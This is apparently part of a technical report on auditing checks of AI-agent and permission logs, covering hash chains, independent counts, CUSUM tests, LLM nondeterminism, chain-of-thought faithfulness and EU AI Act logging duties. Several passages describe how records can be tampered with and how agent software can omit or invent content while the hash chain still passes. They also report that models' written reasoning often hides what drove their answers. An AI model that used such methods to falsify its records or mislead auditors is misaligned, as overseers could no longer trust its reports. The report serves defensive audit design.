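If someone removes the extra grants from the log, the count used by the CUSUM and the records read by the model both look ordinary. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers can detect tampering by making one careful alteration to each of 115 records of AI agents' work. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. Having a model or a person read the raw records is therefore a poor substitute for protecting them from alteration.

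The usual protection is an append-only log, where software can add entries but not change old ones, combined with a *hash chain*. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old grant breaks its link to the next one. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of AI agents' work, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's earlier work on time-stamping documents.

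A hash chain gives little protection against an administrator who controls both the log and the software that checks it. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that such a person can rewrite the log from any point and recompute all the later hashes. Cutting off the most recent entries is also hard to detect, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that append-only logs still require trust in the operator if the operator also runs the log.

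To make tampering with a log detectable, a second party can record the log's latest hash and number of entries every day. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what AI agents may do, supports this for its log of authorisation decisions. It can also erase the private contents of old entries without breaking the hash chain or losing the fact and outcome of each decision. With a similar design, a company could keep enough of its permission log to recompute old baselines without storing personal details forever.

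Even a perfect hash chain protects only what the software wrote down. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Dai and colleagues made an agent's software leave out or invent content as it wrote its record, and the hash chain still passed its check in all 28 runs.

Detecting omissions requires a record kept by someone other than the party being audited. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that if all the evidence comes from that party, no reliable rule can confirm that every action followed a policy, because the party could have left out a violation. In one constructed case, an agent's signed log contains three emails, while the company's mail gateway recorded four. Dai and colleagues kept a second record outside the agent's software and compared the two records using fixed rules. They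 found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

For permissions, the second source could be the access lists on the systems where people use their rights. Suppose these lists contain 40,000 rights in the morning, and the log then records 115 grants and 60 removals before the next morning:

```
40,000 + 115 - 60 = 40,055
```

If the lists then contain 40,067 rights, at least 12 changes do not match the log. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare recorded stocks of material with measured ones. They need a statistical test because their measurements have errors, but the company can count access rights exactly. Once it has allowed for delays between systems, even a difference of one deserves an explanation.

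The comparison works only if a different team controls the access lists or the copies of them. It can also miss an access right that someone grants and removes between two counts, so that team should take extra counts at random times.

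## Which verdict is easier to audit

An auditor can use sealed logs and independent counts to check whether the evidence is intact, but also has to decide, perhaps months after the run, whether the checker drew the right conclusion from it. For the permission count, the auditor might ask why the checker reported a problem on day 60, or why it reported none on day 45. Answering such questions takes four kinds of work, and neither precomputed statistics nor raw history is better for all four.

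| Task | Fixed test | Model searching raw history |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the verdict | exact, from the counts and settings | the same input can give a different answer |
| Trace it to evidence | exact, but stops at the daily count | reaches single records, but the stated reason may not be the real one |
| Judge the method | one set of choices, made in advance | new choices on every run |
| Find what the check missed | possible only with the raw records | possible only with the raw records, though the stored queries show where the model looked |

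### Recomputing the verdict

An auditor can recompute a CUSUM in a spreadsheet from the daily counts, the baseline mean, the slack, the threshold and the starting sum. The main risk is late data. In the noise-free example, if three of the grants from day 54 had reached the log a day late, the code would have computed a sum of 49.5 instead of 52.5 and raised its alarm on day 55. An auditor working from the complete log would get day 54 and might suspect tampering. The company should therefore store each count as the test used it, along with any later correction.

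A language model can give different answers to the same input. It writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token and picking one, and the *temperature* setting controls how random the pick is. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time, but in practice it often isn't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because rounding removes each 4, while 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce slightly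 different probabilities at different times. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a reproducible mode for the model-serving software SGLang, also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem.

Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to describe Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to *batch-invariant* code, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

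This experiment counted differences in wording, so it doesn't show how often a verdict would change. Clear cases should be fairly stable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary across several kinds of hardware and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A checker that gives "normal" a probability of 0.99 will almost always give the same verdict again, but one that is split 0.51 to 0.49 may not. Auditors are most likely to question these borderline verdicts. A model that searches a log also has more chances to diverge, because one different word in an early query can lead it to different records.

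Making output reproducible slows generation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary code, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a later overhead of about 34% in SGLang. On a shared server, reproducibility can also slow other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring reproducible output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it and redoing any part that fails the check. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists several newer schemes for text models, including CoRun and BlockLock, so the engineering problem looks solvable.

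A company that runs an open model on its own machine can turn on a reproducible mode, but it also has to preserve the hardware and software versions, since a change in either can alter the rounding. Even if this doubled the running time, it would hardly matter for a checker that runs once a day. Fixing the random seed is not enough because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random choice of tokens and leaves the numerical differences in place. A company that rents a model depends on what the provider offers.

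If exact reproduction isn't possible, the auditor can rerun the stored input many times and report how often the verdict changes. Even if 20 out of 20 verdicts match, up to 14% of runs could still give a different answer, at 95% confidence. With 100 out of 100 matching, that limit falls to about 3%.

Logging the run helps with some of this:

| What the company stores | What the auditor can recover | What stays unknown |
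|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt and settings | the same setup, while the model remains available | the same output, unless inference is reproducible |
| Every query and its full result | the evidence the model received | which part of it affected the verdict |
| The model's written reasoning and answer | what the model wrote | whether that reasoning produced the answer |

Stored query results are particularly useful because the auditor can feed them back to the model without running the queries again. The model then uses the same evidence it had on day 60, even if the log has changed since.

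### Tracing the verdict to evidence

An auditor can trace the CUSUM's alarm on day 54 entirely to daily terms. Its sum of 52.5 consists of 14 terms, from 0.5 on day 41 to 7 on day 54, and the last five days contribute 30 of it. But the terms are calculated from daily counts, so the alarm shows only that the count changed. It doesn't show which accounts issued the extra grants or whether anyone approved them.

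A model's account can go further. It might include the claims that A17 issued 190 grants in a week, that most were rights to export data, and that this is why the pattern is no longer normal. The auditor can confirm the first two with a query, but the log contains no evidence for or against the third, which is about what caused the model's verdict.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that the reasoning a model writes before its answer, called a *chain of thought*, can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision, and that people then trust the model for the wrong reason. Researchers often test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and looking for cases where the hint changes the model's answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models acknowledged relying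 on such hints less than 20% of the time.

Other results are more favourable. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training, although that work used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but also that models often keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. A drift checker probably needs some of its written steps, since it cannot get A17's count without the query. It is less certain that the step from "190 grants" to "not normal" is faithful, because that judgment could also depend on something the model doesn't mention, such as the account's name.

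An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the part of the input it cites and running the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a short program and misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min" but didn't work as a maximum and a minimum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30 responses. Such a test gives much better evidence of a cause than asking the model to explain its answer. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such edits, cost about $1 to $2.

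The same method suits a memoryless checker, because its stored input contains everything it received. Suppose the checker passes the day-60 rise as normal, citing 15% staff growth. The auditor changes the staff list to show 3% growth and reruns the check 30 times with each version. If the model still answers "normal" in nearly every run, its verdict did not depend on staff growth. At five cents a run, the 60 runs cost $3. Thirty runs per version can reveal only large effects, since chance can easily shift the difference between the two rates of "normal" verdicts by 10 percentage points or more. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points. They also screened out edits that changed several things at once, which an auditor should avoid too.

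No good shortcut exists yet. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none made it better at forecasting the effect of an edit. Training models on explanations of their own behaviour had mixed results. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confidently worded and often wrong. The question is still open, and the paper cites work by Mayne and colleagues, who argue that self-explanations help predict behaviour. For now, a company should run the edits soon after an important verdict, before the provider retires the model.

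### Judging whether the method was suitable

An auditor can reproduce a change-point statistic exactly and still be misled if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital algorithm predicts which patients will develop an infection, and a CUSUM counts its wrong predictions. If doctors treat every patient the algorithm flags, fewer of them fall ill, and the predictions start to look wrong. The CUSUM then raises an alarm because the algorithm is helping, and recomputing the sum won't reveal the mistake.

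Hospitals can't prevent drift by leaving their algorithms unchanged. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) warn that clinical algorithms are sensitive to changes in their environment and can lose accuracy even after a successful introduction. They therefore recommend continual monitoring, which requires someone to choose what the monitor measures.

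For a fixed test on the permission count, the auditor needs to see at least these choices:

| Choice | What the auditor should see | Example of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | the query that produces the count | the query leaves out automated accounts, including A17 |
| Baseline dates | the dates and the reason for them | a holiday month makes ordinary business look like a rise |
| Slack | the daily excess the company can accept indefinitely | a slack of 10 delays the expected alarm from day 54 to day 64 |
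| Threshold | the intended false-alarm rate | on a series with twice the scatter, 50 gives a false alarm about every 27 days |
| Resets | who reset the sum, when and why | with weekly resets, a lasting rise of 10 takes the expected sum only to 35 |
| Changes over time | a dated history of all settings | raising the threshold to 110 on day 59 hides the day-60 sum of 105 |

The auditor should also ask which designs the company tried and rejected. A designer who tests ten settings on old data and keeps the one with the fewest alarms may have chosen a test that misses existing problems.

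The choices behind precomputed statistics fit on one page and apply every day until someone changes them. A model that searches the raw history chooses its groupings, comparison period and calculations afresh on each run, so a daily check produces 365 sets of choices a year. An auditor can probably review only a sample of these, so it may be more useful to test the whole procedure on old logs with planted drifts. The model's instructions still need direct review, because a question about only the total would not cover a drift like A17's.

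### Finding what the check missed

An auditor who suspects that a test missed something needs to run a different test on the same period. How much the company kept determines which tests are possible:

| What the company kept | What the auditor can test later |
|---|---|
| The latest CUSUM value | whether that value is above the threshold |
| All daily CUSUM values and settings | the original alarms, and the counts on some days |
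| Daily totals | any slack, threshold or baseline for the total |
| Daily totals by account | shifts between accounts, including A17's |
| Raw records | any question about the fields in the log |

The stored CUSUM values are more informative than they look. On days when the sum is above zero, the auditor can work backwards to the count:

```
x_t = S_t - S_(t-1) + mean + k
```

For day 54 this gives 52.5 − 45.5 + 100 + 5 = 112. On days when the sum is zero, the formula gives only an upper limit. For most of the quiet baseline period, the auditor would therefore know little except that the count was at most about 105, which isn't enough to check whether the baseline was right.

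Discarding the raw records therefore makes both the statistic and the model harder to audit. Without them, nobody can confirm that the query counted the right grants or look for drift in another stream. The company's log would need little storage, since it grows by roughly 38,000 records a year, or about 8 MB at 200 bytes each. A company with far more telemetry could keep full records for selected periods and totals by account for the rest.

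Old records also let an auditor use a newer model to search a period that an older model passed as normal. The auditor should give the newer model only the data available on the day in question and, as with any free search, check any discovery against other records.

An auditor reviewing a searching model's past verdict can also use the stored queries to find what the model didn't check. For example, if the model never grouped grants by resource over 30 days, the auditor can see that gap and start there.

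### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some companies will have to keep such records by law. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes three relevant duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk:

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and support later monitoring |
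| 19 | the provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
| 72 | the provider must run a documented monitoring system that collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime |

An internal check on permission grants is probably not itself a high-risk system. But a company that sells an AI recruitment tool, which the Act lists as high-risk, could use the same kind of checker to monitor that tool.

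The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 12 and 19. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments. Systems put on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

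Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reads the law this way for products in Section A of Annex I in its entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. The practical effect is unclear because the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

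Neither input alone meets all three duties. A CUSUM value is not a record of events, so a provider that kept only the statistic would not meet Articles 12 and 19. A raw log could satisfy both, but Article 72 also requires the provider to analyse the data under a documented plan. The Act does not prescribe a statistical test, so either a CUSUM or a model's regular searches could form part of that analysis.

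The six-month minimum is also short for detecting slow drift, because a provider that deletes each record after about 183 days will have deleted the whole baseline by around day 213. The provider can keep records longer where the purpose justifies it, but must comply with data protection law because a permission log identifies employees.

### Two sample audit records

The records below cover the original drift on day 60, with every count at its expected value. Both leave out the hashes and access controls that protect the stored data. The first is for the fixed test:

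```
verdict:          ALARM since day 54
sum / threshold:  105 / 50
counts used:      days 1-60, stored as first read
late corrections: none
count query:      all granting accounts, version 3
baseline:         days 1-30, mean 100, approved by two people
slack:            5, chosen to find a rise of 10 a day
resets:           none
setting changes:  none since day 31
rejected designs: slack 2, threshold 98
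recomputed by:    second team, sum 105, exact match
raw records:      kept for days 1-60
not tested:       falls in the total; shifts between accounts
```

The second is for a model that searched the log. Its repeat and edit results are invented for illustration:

```
verdict:          grants no longer at the normal rate
model:            exact version, temperature 0
instructions:     version 7, stored in full
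query 1:          grants by day, days 1-60
query 2:          grants by granting account, days 1-30
query 3:          grants by granting account, days 54-60
query results:    stored in full
reason given:     days 54-60 average 113.5, against 100
reason checked:   figures confirmed by fixed code
repeat runs:      same verdict in 19 of 20
edit test:        days 31-60 set to 100 a day;
                  same verdict in 1 of 20
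raw records:      kept for days 1-60
not examined:     14 of the 15 groupings
```

The second team can recompute the first record in well under a second. The repeat runs and the edit test in the second record take 40 model calls, or about $2 at five cents each, so a company might run them only for alarms and a random sample of days without alarms.
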